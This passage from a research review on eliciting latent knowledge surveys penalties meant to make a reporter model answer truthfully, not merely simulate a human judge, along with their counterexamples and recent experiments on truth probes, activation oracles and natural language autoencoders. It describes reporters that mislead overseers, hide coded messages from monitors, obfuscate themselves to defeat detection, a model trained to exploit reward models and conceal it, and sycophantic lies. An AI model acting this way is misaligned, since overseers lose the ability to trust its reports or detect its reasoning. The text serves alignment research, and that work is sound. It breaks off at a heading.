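For a speed penalty to favour the direct translator over the human simulator, the questions have to get harder as the predictor grows. In an invented example, the translator takes 500 steps per question, while the simulator takes 100 steps to process the footage and another 10 for each possible explanation it has to check. The simulator is faster with 20 explanations, when it takes 300 steps, but slower with 100, when it takes 1,100. If a larger predictor raises the translator's time to 5,000 steps, the simulator is slower only when it has more than 490 explanations to check.

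A few hard questions may not be enough to make the penalty favour the translator, because training adds up the penalty over all questions. Suppose only 1% of scenes involve 100 possible explanations and the rest involve none. A simulator that can tell which scenes are which takes an average of 110 steps, far fewer than the translator's 500.

Making questions as hard as possible doesn't work either, as encrypted text shows. The operator could write a message, encrypt it out of sight and leave the encrypted version in front of the camera. The training question would be what the message says. The operator knows the answer, so the label would be correct. An observer would need an impossibly long time to work it out, so the question seems ideal for exposing a human simulator.

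However, the predictor can't decrypt the message either, and it doesn't need to in order to predict footage of the scrambled text. So its state contains no answer for the direct translator to read. Both reporters get the question wrong, and the human simulator can do so quickly by giving up.

A useful question is one that the predictor must solve to predict well, but that takes a long time to solve using the judge's own reasoning. Somebody must also know the answer to write the label. Asking about the operator's tampering comes close to meeting these conditions, because choosing a trick is much easier than working out afterwards which one somebody used. The trick also affects the footage, so the predictor has a reason to identify it. For an emergency, Christiano and colleagues recommend questions that are as demanding as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really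 happened. They say they have no good method for producing such questions, and would rely on highly skilled people to invent them case by case.

The translator must also save more time than any alternative, not just run faster than the simplest human simulator. A simulator might learn to check the most likely weaknesses first, or to recognise scenes where checking is pointless. If such shortcuts save more time than translation does, training will select for them.

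The fastest shortcut is to memorise the answers. A reporter that stored a table of the 10,000 training scenes and their labels would answer each one almost instantly but be useless for any new scene. To prevent this, developers would have to penalise complexity as well as time, which brings back the problem of a translator that is too complex. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a forum post on preferring fast programs, argues that whether a speed penalty favours a reporter that reuses the predictor's work depends on how developers define speed. They could define it, for example, as the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. The reporter's complexity also counts, so training could still favour the human simulator unless developers balance the two penalties very carefully.

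### Whether a judge with AI help is harder to simulate

The large-predictor counterexample treats the judge's model as fixed, but AI assistants could keep extending it. Developers who put more resources into the predictor can also put more into the assistants, and the judge will learn more. The human simulator may therefore grow along with the predictor and never receive a lower penalty than the truthful reporter.

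This objection is stronger for time than for complexity. There may be a limit to how complex a picture of the world people can reach by doing science, even with help. The assistants may also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case simulating them would add little to the reporter's complexity. The time needed to simulate them has no such limit. Training the reporter may take relatively few high-quality labels, so developers could use an enormous amount of computation to produce each one. A reporter that had to reproduce that computation would be very slow.

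The Alignment Research Center accepts that simulating an AI-assisted judge may turn out to be too slow or too complex, and that such a judge might even be right about everything, in which case the simulator would do no harm. But it thinks anyone relying on this needs a new argument showing why the simulation is slow or complex and how developers can make sure the training questions require that simulation. The second part is harder, because if a casual viewer would give the same labels as a judge who has spent a million hours studying physics with AI help, the reporter can simulate the casual viewer instead.

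### Extracting a translator from a bad reporter

A speed penalty might be useful even if it never produces an honest reporter. Suppose the fastest reporter reads from the predictor's state that the operator used weakness number 9. It then checks whether the judge could have discovered this, and answers "No" only if so. This extra check makes the reporter dishonest when a trick is beyond the judge's understanding. But the reporter saves time by translating, so it must contain a direct translator, or at least the information needed to build one.

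Christiano and colleagues would be happy with this result, because they think the hardest part is finding any training task for which direct translation is useful. If developers knew which extra tricks a fast reporter would use, they could supply those tricks and search for the component that gave the lowest total loss when combined with them. That component should be the direct translator, which developers could then use without the tricks.

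People generally won't know the tricks, which depend on details of the predictor, the judge and the training questions. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them by *imitative generalisation*, in which training searches for information that helps people do a task, instead of training a network to do it directly. People with AI help would try to match the labels while using as little computation as possible. Training would search for the information that helped them most, which might include a direct translator and various shortcuts. Afterwards, the same people would use this information to answer questions truthfully instead of trying to score well.

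This works only if imitative generalisation is at least as good as ordinary gradient descent at finding fast ways to match the labels. If it isn't, people may never receive the translator that the fast reporter uses. People's common sense might help the search, but the information also has to be in a form they can use, which may be less efficient than leaving it inside a network. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve their penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to rely on direct translation at all.

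### The lack of experiments

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether pressure towards simplicity or speed makes a model more honest. The case for these penalties still rests on arguments and invented examples. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, another forum post, argues without an experiment that penalising computation would make training less likely to produce deceptive programs, which behave well in training to pursue other aims later. This is a different failure from human simulation, since a human simulator need not have any aims of its own.

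Small experiments seem possible. In the Game of Life, researchers know the true position of every object, so they could train reporters under each penalty and see how large the objects must be before training produces the human simulator. The results would show whether the penalties affect gradient descent in the way these arguments require, though they would not settle what happens in a powerful AI system.

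## Penalising answers by how they connect to the model's internals

The direct translator uses the predictor's inferences about the diamond, while the human simulator uses the predicted footage. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter based on which information it uses, or how its answers change when the predictor's state changes, rather than how much computation it does.

Such a penalty helps only if the predictor has a suitable internal structure, and every proposal so far has a counterexample in which the predictor lacks it. The counterexamples to complexity and speed penalties assume a predictor so large that simulating the judge is simpler and faster than translating. A new proposal that fails under that assumption alone adds little protection in the worst case. One that fails only when the predictor also has some other awkward feature at least narrows the range of predictors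 for which training goes wrong.

### Reading what the predictor computes late

The predictor computes the footage last, since further computation would serve no purpose once the forecast is complete. Christiano and colleagues call variables computed late "downstream" and those computed earlier "upstream". They find it suspicious if a reporter needs the finished footage to say where the diamond is, because the predictor must have modelled the diamond in order to predict the footage.

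Under their proposal, the reporter chooses which activations to read, and the penalty covers all the computation behind them:

**total loss = answer loss + weight × (predictor's computation up to the activations read + reporter's own computation)**

The penalty includes the reporter's own computation because otherwise the reporter could read the raw inputs, which add almost nothing to the penalty, and redo the predictor's work without being penalised. The proposal resembles attaching a reporter to every layer of a network, where a layer is one stage of its calculations, and preferring the earliest layer that gives good answers. The pseudocode simplifies this by giving the reporter only the opening footage, the actions and the random numbers from which the predictor generated one possible future. A penalty on running time is then enough, because the reporter needs longer to recompute whatever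 the predictor computes late.

The proposal assumes that the predictor computes events in a useful order, for example by simulating the scene minute by minute. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond at minute 10, and the screen rips on camera at minute 70. If each simulated minute takes one unit of computation, the honest reporter can answer "No" after 10 units. The human simulator needs 70, because its answer depends on whether the judge will see a clue, and the simulation doesn't show that until minute 70.

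But the reporter with the lowest penalty reads the predictor's variables gradually and stops once it is confident of the answer. If the predictor is huge, each further variable adds so much to the penalty that the reporter gains by searching hard for a reason to stop. An honest reporter answers "Yes" when it finds good evidence that the diamond will stay in the room. A bad reporter also accepts good evidence that the judge will *believe* the diamond is in the room. Both rules give correct answers in scenes where the judge is right, and the looser rule sometimes gives them sooner.

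In another case, a robber first rigs the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. He leaves no clue, and he will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the judge certainly won't believe the diamond is gone, but the robber may or may not take it. The bad reporter stops reading there and answers "Yes", while the honest reporter has to keep reading to find out what the robber does.

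This counterexample requires a large predictor and some training scenes in which the looser rule saves time, but the predictor can store facts in an ordinary way. The bad reporter may still use translation along with its shortcuts, so developers might be able to extract a translator from it. Christiano and colleagues list this penalty among those they would try in an emergency.

Language models seem to work out some truths in earlier layers than others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of four small models. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a "truth direction" is one that separates true statements from false ones. In a Llama model with 32 layers, probes from layer 4 onward almost perfectly separated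 true and false statements about a single city. Good truth directions emerged in much later layers for arithmetic and for statements that required counting cities in a longer list.

The early layers were also misleading. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Between layers 4 and 10, the score on negated statements was close to 0, which means the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

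A penalty on downstream reading would push a reporter towards those early layers. Negated statements in the training set would expose this mistake, because the reporter would get their labels wrong. An early signal that matched the truth on every training question would be harder to catch. The experiment also doesn't settle the robber's case, because it didn't compare what is true with what a judge would believe.

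### Reading many activations

In the Alignment Research Center's contest, six people won prizes for proposals that penalise a reporter for depending on too many parts of the predictor. They hoped that an honest answer would need only a few of the predictor's intermediate results, whereas a simulator would need a detailed picture of the footage.

In the adaptive version, the reporter chooses what to read for each question, and the penalty rises with the number of activations it reads. This version also fails in the robber example. One variable recording that the robber has rigged the camera may be enough to predict what the judge will believe, while finding out whether he takes the diamond may require reading hundreds more. The Alignment Research Center describes this counterexample as structurally identical to the one for downstream variables, so it needs no substantial new assumption.

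Some entrants proposed training another model, a reconstructor, to predict the footage from whatever the reporter has read, and penalising the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. But a reporter can avoid this penalty and still predict what the judge will believe, because that doesn't require the details of the footage. For example, it can infer from the variable for the rigged camera that the diamond will appear safe, even though that variable doesn't specify where the shadows fall.

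Developers could instead choose in advance a small set of activations that the reporter may read for each question, so that it can't switch to the rigged-camera variable when doing so would lower its penalty. This would suit a predictor that stores facts in local and predictable places. In the Game of Life, for example, the reporter could determine whether an object is at a given place by reading only the nearby cells at the right time.

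The fixed version fails if the predictor keeps a list of claims in some internal language and adds each claim as it notices it. The diamond's position might be claim 12 in one scene and claim 4,051 in the next. No small fixed set would hold the answer, so developers would again have to let the reporter choose, which brings back the problem of the robber. This counterexample does need a further pessimistic assumption, that the predictor's storage has no predictable layout.

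A third version gives each of many reporters a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. Suppose translation needs 500 particular activations, simulation needs 5 others, and developers keep each activation with 99.8% probability. About 37% of subsets then allow translation, but 99% of those also allow simulation, so only about 1 subset in 270 allows translation alone. A large ensemble would include a few of these, but if the predictor kept three copies of each activation the simulator needs, only about 1 subset in 68 million would allow translation alone. This version fails when simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, especially if the predictor stores them redundantly. Dropping activations in cleverer patterns might improve the odds, but the Alignment Research Center expects the same kind of counterexample to apply.

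### How local and how linear truth is in language models

Experiments on language models give mixed evidence about whether a reporter could find the truth in a fixed place. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that in three models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families, linear probes trained on one task generally failed on others. Different subject areas occupied orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions at right angles to each other), so a probe for one area would detect almost nothing in another. Some pairs of tasks overlapped, and probes transferred better between those.

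Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that a common truth direction is missing, because the probe may have learned a narrower one. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they found that probes trained on any one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others.

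The same probes, trained on other kinds of truth, barely beat guessing on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, first on their own and then with a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so the model did have a direction that worked for all of them.

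This is encouraging about what the model represents, but less so for the SmartVault. Ying and colleagues could label the sycophantic lies by comparing them with the model's earlier answers. The vault's owner has no labels for scenes in which the judge is wrong, which are the scenes where the direction matters. A direction learned from easy scenes might fail on those scenes, as the factual probes failed on sycophantic lies.

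The right activations to read can also change during training. Probes for ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the Llama model was trained to be a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. Developers who chose a fixed set of activations early on would have to check that it still worked after later training.

Even a perfect linear probe wouldn't show that truth depends on only a few activations. In the 32-layer Llama model that Poulis and colleagues studied, each probe read all 4,096 activations at a layer. Developers could count directions instead of single activations, so that reading a truth direction would add only a small penalty. But reading a direction for what the judge will believe would then add an equally small penalty, if the predictor had such a direction.

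Poulis and colleagues also found that linear truth directions were reliable mainly for recalling facts, and failed when a model had to compute and store intermediate results. Working out that an elaborate theft has taken place seems closer to a long calculation than to recalling a fact. So the evidence supports using a fixed, simple method to read truth from a model's internals for some easy questions, but not yet for the questions that motivate these penalties.

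### Working with many predictors

A direct translator works with only one predictor. To check for the diamond, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense with any predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator depends only on where the predictor stores the footage, so its answers would still look sensible if developers changed everything else in the predictor.

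Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with. "Works well" means roughly that its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted footage. Nobody can count all such predictors, so their algorithm measures how simple a predictor can be while still working with the reporter. It starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to look for the simplest alternative. Leaving out the terms for implausible answers, the penalty is:

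**penalty = complexity of real predictor − complexity of simplest alternative + complexity of reporter**

The direct translator should do well because it contains a lot of information about the predictor. Anyone who knew the judge's concepts and how each one corresponds to the predictor's variables would already know much of how the predictor works. Any predictor that fits the translator must therefore be nearly as complex as the real one, so the first two terms almost cancel.

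These invented numbers compare the two reporters with a third, a simulator that has memorised the predictor:

| Reporter | Its own complexity | Real predictor | Simplest alternative | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 300 | 1,000 | 900 | **400** |
| Human simulator | 100 | 1,000 | 300 | 800 |
| Simulator that has memorised the predictor | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

A plain complexity penalty would select the human simulator, whose complexity is 100 against the translator's 300. The new penalty selects the translator.

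The proposed counterexample is the simulator that has memorised the predictor. Before each answer, it compares a randomly chosen part of the predictor with its stored description. If they match, it simulates the judge; otherwise, it answers with nonsense. It therefore works with only one predictor, as the translator is supposed to, and the checks take little extra time. In the table, it loses only because describing the predictor takes 1,000 units.

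If the predictor took 20 units to describe, the memorising simulator's penalty would be 120 and the translator's would be at least 300. The proposal therefore assumes a predictor so complex that recognising it would add a lot to the penalty. More generally, the translator's penalty must be higher than the simulator's if the translator is more complex than the human simulator and the predictor combined, because the first two terms add at most the predictor's complexity to the simulator's penalty.

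A predictor can be enormous and still easy to recognise. In the Game of Life, for example, the grid can have any number of cells, but the same few rules govern all of them. A simulator can store those rules and check a handful of cells against them, while the translator still has to store the full pattern of every large object. The counterexample therefore rests on a further pessimistic assumption, that the predictor is simple to describe as well as large.

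A realistic predictor might not be that simple. Besides the rules, it has to represent which starting conditions are likely, and in the real world these include people and their psychology. Christiano and colleagues reply that both reporters already describe how the judge answers questions, so both make the human part of the predictor easier to describe. The translator would still need to offset its extra complexity elsewhere. They don't consider the question completely settled, but they think the penalty is promising when the predictor is far more complex than the reporter, which they think is usually the case.

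The algorithm also has practical weaknesses. The simplest alternative might be a predictor that assigns zero probability to anything interesting ever happening, since a reporter can easily give plausible answers about an uneventful room. Developers would have to reject such predictors by checking whether they give events reasonable probabilities. A reporter might also lower its penalty by making the search for alternatives so hard that gradient descent fails to find a simpler predictor, even if many exist.

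Two contest entries proposed penalising any reporter that developers could easily adapt to work with many predictors. This was meant to catch the memorising simulator, which developers could adapt by removing its check. But training could produce an obfuscated version whose parts are so entangled that removing the check would be as hard as building a new simulator. The Alignment Research Center argues that this version would still be simpler and faster than the translator in the cases it already considers, so this objection needs no new assumption about how the predictor represents the world.

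### Answers that jump

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber tries repeatedly to hide a theft behind a screen showing a film of the diamond still in place. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. In the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames, so the judge can't see it happen.

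The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and so are the direct translator's descriptions of them. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone for the first nine attempts, then suddenly changes to safe for the tenth.

To penalise such jumps, developers need to measure how much the world has changed. The most direct way is to find pairs of scenes for which the predictor's activations are close together. A simple version of the penalty would then be:

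**penalty = average of (difference between answers ÷ distance between activations)**

Developers could use questions whose answers should vary smoothly, such as the position or angle of an object. The penalty doesn't require labelled scenes, so it can cover cases that the judge doesn't understand.

The proposal assumes that the predictor represents the world continuously, so that similar activations correspond to similar situations. A predictor that describes the world in sentences would break this assumption. "The diamond is in the room" and "The diamond is not in the room" differ by one short word but describe opposite situations. An honest reporter has to change its answer completely after this small change in the predictor's state, so it receives a large penalty. A human simulator could have smoother answers and a lower penalty.

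Developers could try to train the predictor to use a more continuous code, for example by requiring its predicted footage, or the way its state develops over time, to vary smoothly with its activations. Such a code may not always exist, and the world itself can change abruptly. A ball slightly too slow to cross a hill rolls back, and seconds later it is far from where a slightly faster ball would be. The Alignment Research Center found no definition of continuity that avoids these problems and gives the translator the advantage. Its counterexample requires a predictor that is large and also codes the world in a particular way.

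Results on negated statements suggest that one language model can contain both kinds of code. A linear probe's score changes smoothly with the activations, so a truth direction that works for all statements is close to what the proposal needs. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along such a general direction, and how much lay along one that reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the general direction explained about 10% and the reversing one about 38%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

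Developers who measured distances between activations would therefore get better results from the middle layers than from early ones, at least for simple facts. This conflicts with the penalty on downstream reading, which favours early layers. Truth directions for arithmetic and counting also stabilised less clearly with depth, so a suitable layer for those questions may be harder to find.

### Editing the predictor and checking the answers

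Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal tests a reporter by changing the predictor's state. The judge asks the reporter about an ordinary scene and then poses a hypothetical, such as "What if the diamond were in the thief's bag?" The procedure finds the smallest edit to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say the diamond is in the bag. It then recomputes everything downstream of the edit, and the reporter answers further questions about the new state. If the judge finds the answers implausible, the reporter receives a penalty.

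Suppose the judge asks for a state in which the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it on the pedestal. With a direct translator, the edit could move the diamond in the predictor's state and add whatever is needed to keep the footage the same. With an ordinary human simulator, no edit will work, because its answers depend on the footage, which must not change. Unlike in other scenes with deceptive footage, the judge knows what has happened here, because the judge specified it.

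The proposal assumes that the predictor has causal variables that developers can edit one at a time. Such editing is easiest if the predictor works like a Bayes net and each of the reporter's answers depends on a fixed group of variables. Developers can then change the diamond's position, leave unrelated facts alone, and let the effects propagate through the predictor. If the predictor is assumed to store facts in unpredictable places, it is unclear which changes edit the diamond and which edit something else. The same assumption also defeats the fixed set of activations.

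If developers respond by accepting whichever edit changes the fewest activations, training can produce a reporter that treats the edit as a coded instruction. This reporter checks one fixed part of the predictor's state, which the Alignment Research Center calls the signal. It simulates the judge as usual unless the signal looks altered, in which case it interprets the alteration as an instruction.

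For example, changing three activations in the signal might mean "the diamond is in the thief's bag". The reporter decodes this and simulates a judge who sees the footage but has been told to suppose that the diamond is in the bag. The reporter's answers will then satisfy the real judge. Moving the diamond in the predictor's own account might require changing thousands of activations, so the procedure will select the coded message as the smallest edit and leave that account unchanged.

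Adding random noise after each edit might erase the message. But a reporter could repeat the message in many places, and the noise could disturb the facts that an honest reporter needs. Developers would have to show that the noise did more damage to the code than to the translation.

Researchers can separate some kinds of truth-related information in language models. Ying and colleagues erased the linear information about truth in chosen subject areas. Some probes then fell to chance in those areas but still worked perfectly in the area they were trained on. This gives only limited support to editing one thing at a time, since erasing a category of information is much cruder than moving one diamond.

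They also tried steering the model by pushing its activations along a chosen direction while it ran. Pushing along a direction specific to one subject area made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing along the general truth direction made its performance slightly worse. A probe may therefore read the truth from a direction that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. If an honest reporter relied on such a direction, developers could edit it and rerun the predictor without producing the expected consequences, and the check would then penalise the reporter.

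## Rewarding answers that carry information to another model

A human simulator answers from the predicted footage alone, so its answers leave out most of what the predictor has inferred. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest therefore proposed rewarding reporters for answers that carry information about the predictor's state, as well as for matching the judge's labels.

### Answers that vary

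The simplest version rewards variety:

**total loss = answer loss − weight × variability of the answers**

Developers could measure variability by how hard the answers are to predict, or by how much they change when the predictor's state changes.

A reporter can earn this reward without translating anything. Suppose the footage looks normal and the judge would put the chance of a fake at 10%. The reporter simulates the judge to get that figure, then converts the predictor's activations into an arbitrary number between 0 and 1, much as a program turns a "seed" into random numbers. It answers "gone" if the number is below 0.1. Its answers now depend on fine details of the activations but not on whether the diamond is there. In scenes where the judge is certain, the simulated probability is 0 or 1, so the arbitrary number has no effect and the answers still match the labels.

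This reporter may get a higher reward than the truthful one because its random answers can have more entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If thieves fake the footage in 2% of such scenes, the true answers have an entropy of 0.14 bits per scene, while the random ones have 0.47. Using the activations as a seed also adds little work to simulating the judge, so the counterexample relies only on the familiar assumption that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. The Alignment Research Center gave the best proposals of this kind an honourable mention instead of a prize.

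### Answers that help a second model

Random answers vary, but they are hard to use. The most common prize-winning idea, which 16 of the winning individuals or teams submitted in some form, was to reward answers for being useful to a second, *auxiliary* model. Usually this model reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations. If *h* stands for the activations, *a* for the answers and *R*(*a*) for the auxiliary model's guess, the objective is:

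**total loss = answer loss + weight × average of ‖*h* − *R*(*a*)‖²**

The last term is the squared distance between the real activations and the guess. Developers train the auxiliary model to make this distance small, and they train the reporter to give answers that help the auxiliary model do so.

The random-seed reporter does badly here if the auxiliary model has limited computing power. The reporter's answers depend on the activations, but the auxiliary model might have to try vast numbers of possible activations to find which ones produce those answers. A plain statement that the diamond is in the thief's bag is much easier to use.

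Other entrants gave the auxiliary model a different job, such as predicting later footage or defending the vault's sensors. Replacing the auxiliary model with a person makes the proposal worse, because a human simulator's answers can be more useful to a person than a direct translator's. The simulator can read all the predicted footage before it answers, then describe a world in which a person's usual reasoning would lead to that footage. The direct translator gives true facts, but a person who doesn't understand the trick may predict the wrong footage from them. However, producing answers that fit all the later footage takes more computation.

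Another proposal made the predictor depend on the reporter. Partway through a forecast, the reporter would translate the predictor's state into human terms, a second AI would reason about it in those terms, and the reporter would translate the result back for the predictor to use. A human simulator would gain nothing from this help, because it has to do the human-style reasoning anyway.

But an honest description may not be the best way to use the second AI. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, the reporter can describe an imaginary vault where a computer is running that calculation, and say that what happens next depends on the computer's output. The second AI then has to do the calculation to make its forecast. The description is very useful to the predictor but has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

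### Hidden coding

The auxiliary-model reward depends on whether the second model can use the answers, not on what they mean to a person. Because the two models train together, they can develop a private code, a practice known as steganography. The reporter can hide messages in its choice of wording, since many sentences have the same meaning. It can also hide them in its answers to questions that the judge cannot answer, because nobody can mark those answers wrong.

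Arbitrary answers can carry more information than true ones. With 100 independent yes-or-no questions whose true answer is "yes" 95% of the time, truthful answers carry about 29 bits, while arbitrary ones can carry 100. The Alignment Research Center thinks models can almost always pass information through their answers, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that fail for this reason.

Many entrants tried to prevent answers from carrying hidden codes. Allowing only a small set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", prevents the reporter from encoding information in its wording. Consistency constraints penalise contradictory answers, such as that the thief came through the roof and that the roof is undamaged, so the reporter can't generate each answer independently. Both measures could greatly increase the computation needed for hidden coding.

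A reporter could still hide its message in its choice among coherent stories that the judge considers compatible with the footage. Encoding a message this way may often require too much computation, but some facts are easy to vary without contradicting anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Developers can leave out questions about the moon, but not questions about tampering, which the vault's owner most needs answered. Whenever tampering is plausible, the footage leaves many facts uncertain, including whether any tampering occurred. The reporter can then give whichever answer to that question fits its code for passing information to the other model. The Alignment Research Center considered the existence of such convenient facts a substantial further assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that failed only when such facts were available.

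Developers might also penalise long or highly variable answers, because coded answers often vary more than truthful ones. However, this penalty works against a reward for carrying information, and a limit on length could rule out an honest account of a complicated theft.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant using the name "P", won prizes for limiting what the reporter receives. A second model, the compressor, reads the predictor's state and produces a short summary *Z*. The reporter sees only *Z* and must answer a fixed list of questions from it:

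**compressor's loss = error on the questions + weight × (length of *Z*, or success in rebuilding the footage from *Z*)**

The summary should leave out the details that a reporter would need to predict what the judge will believe. But the compressor still sees those details and can run the human simulation itself. It could calculate how likely the judge would consider each combination of answers, then give the likely combinations short codes, as Morse code gives the most common letter a single dot. Such a summary is shorter than an honest one because it contains only what is meaningful to the judge, but it reproduces the judge's mistakes and contains no information about the footage beyond what the answers imply.

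It is unclear whether a compressor could do this in practice. Fifty yes-or-no questions have about 10¹⁵ combinations of answers, which is too many to list. Some settings have approximations that take little compute, but supposing that one is available is a further pessimistic assumption. The Alignment Research Center expects the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate the judge in others, which would again produce a partly honest reporter.

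### Penalising reporters that help to predict the judge

A human simulator contains a model of the judge, so developers could look for that model and penalise it. They would train an auxiliary model to predict the judge's behaviour from the reporter's own activations:

**total loss = answer loss + weight × success in predicting the judge**

Developers could also measure how small a change would turn the reporter into a good predictor of the judge. Either way, the test needs something other than the judge's answers in easy scenes, because the direct translator predicts those too. Developers could use the judge's guesses about doubtful scenes, or the judge's own uncertainty estimates.

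Training can defeat this test with the same kind of obfuscation that protects the memorising simulator. A scrambled simulator gives the same answers as an ordinary one, but no other model can reuse its inner workings. Cryptographers widely consider a very strong form of scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, plausible. If the reporter were scrambled this way, developers could do essentially nothing with it except ask it questions. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the contest entries.

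Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, but not necessarily more complex than the translator. If the simulator's complexity is 100 units and the translator's is 300, the scrambling can add almost 200 units before the translator becomes the simpler reporter. Developers therefore can't tell from a low score on the test whether they have a translator or a scrambled simulator. The penalty also favours the scrambled version over the plain one during training.

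### Language models that read activations

The 2022 proposals included no experiments, but researchers have since trained language models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models that receive another model's activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. An activation oracle is therefore a kind of reporter, and the model it reads corresponds to the predictor.

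The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions given to a chat model, such as one to act like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) before or after the activations. Every example had a known answer, so the oracles trained on the answer loss alone, with no reward for carrying information.

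Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. They also tested models that had learned facts about fictional people, giving them only a person's name. The oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. The oracles must have read something beyond the visible text, which didn't contain the answers. But they often guessed wrongly, and they answered even when they had little evidence, because they hadn't been trained to express uncertainty.

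An oracle can also succeed through *text inversion*, recovering the nearby text from the activations and answering from that. This resembles human simulation, because the answer depends only on what an outsider could have read. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of publicly released oracles to text inversion. The oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently invented them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training on text that the model itself wrote and on questions that text inversion cannot solve. These changes modestly reduced vagueness and invention.

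### Scoring descriptions by reconstruction

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a reward very close to the one in the contest entries. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a description of at most about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Both are trained to reduce the average of ‖*h* − reconstruction‖². This loss is the auxiliary-model term from the 2022 objective without the answer loss, so no judge has to label the descriptions.

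Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, so the squared distance runs from 0 for a perfect reconstruction to 4 for one pointing the opposite way. They report the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes the method's early outputs as often plausible but very lossy, and says they were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

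The reconstruction loss does not require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read each text. They added a KL penalty to the later training.

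These steps keep the text readable, but the verbaliser therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses about what the activations contain, and the penalty holds it near that starting point. A similar setup in the SmartVault would start the reporter close to a human simulator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

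They checked the descriptions by using them to predict known facts, such as a user's occupation. Accuracy improved during training, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the accuracy of the system for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in the models that score answers, and to conceal this. Automated investigators given the descriptions could identify the cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. This is good evidence that a reconstruction reward can bring out information a model does not give unprompted. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model being investigated, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge as well as on the activations.

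### Whether hidden codes appeared

If a description carries a code in its wording, rewording it should destroy the code but preserve the meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction from the altered descriptions was only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions from one released system. This moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the one produced from a different activation's description.

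Rewording doesn't detect a code in false claims, because a faithful paraphrase repeats them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such codes in small models that read stories and market scenes built from a fixed template, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on particular false statements to recover the activation. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, reliance on the coded parts fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while reliance on true claims remained.

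In one run, the code occupied a part of the description about something the model had not yet read. The verbaliser had no information about the true value, so it could use that part for its message. The counterexample of the unanswerable question therefore occurs in a working system. Dingeto's verbalisers had also started from accurate descriptions, so a good starting point does not reliably prevent codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that hidden coding would probably emerge under enough training pressure.

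### False claims

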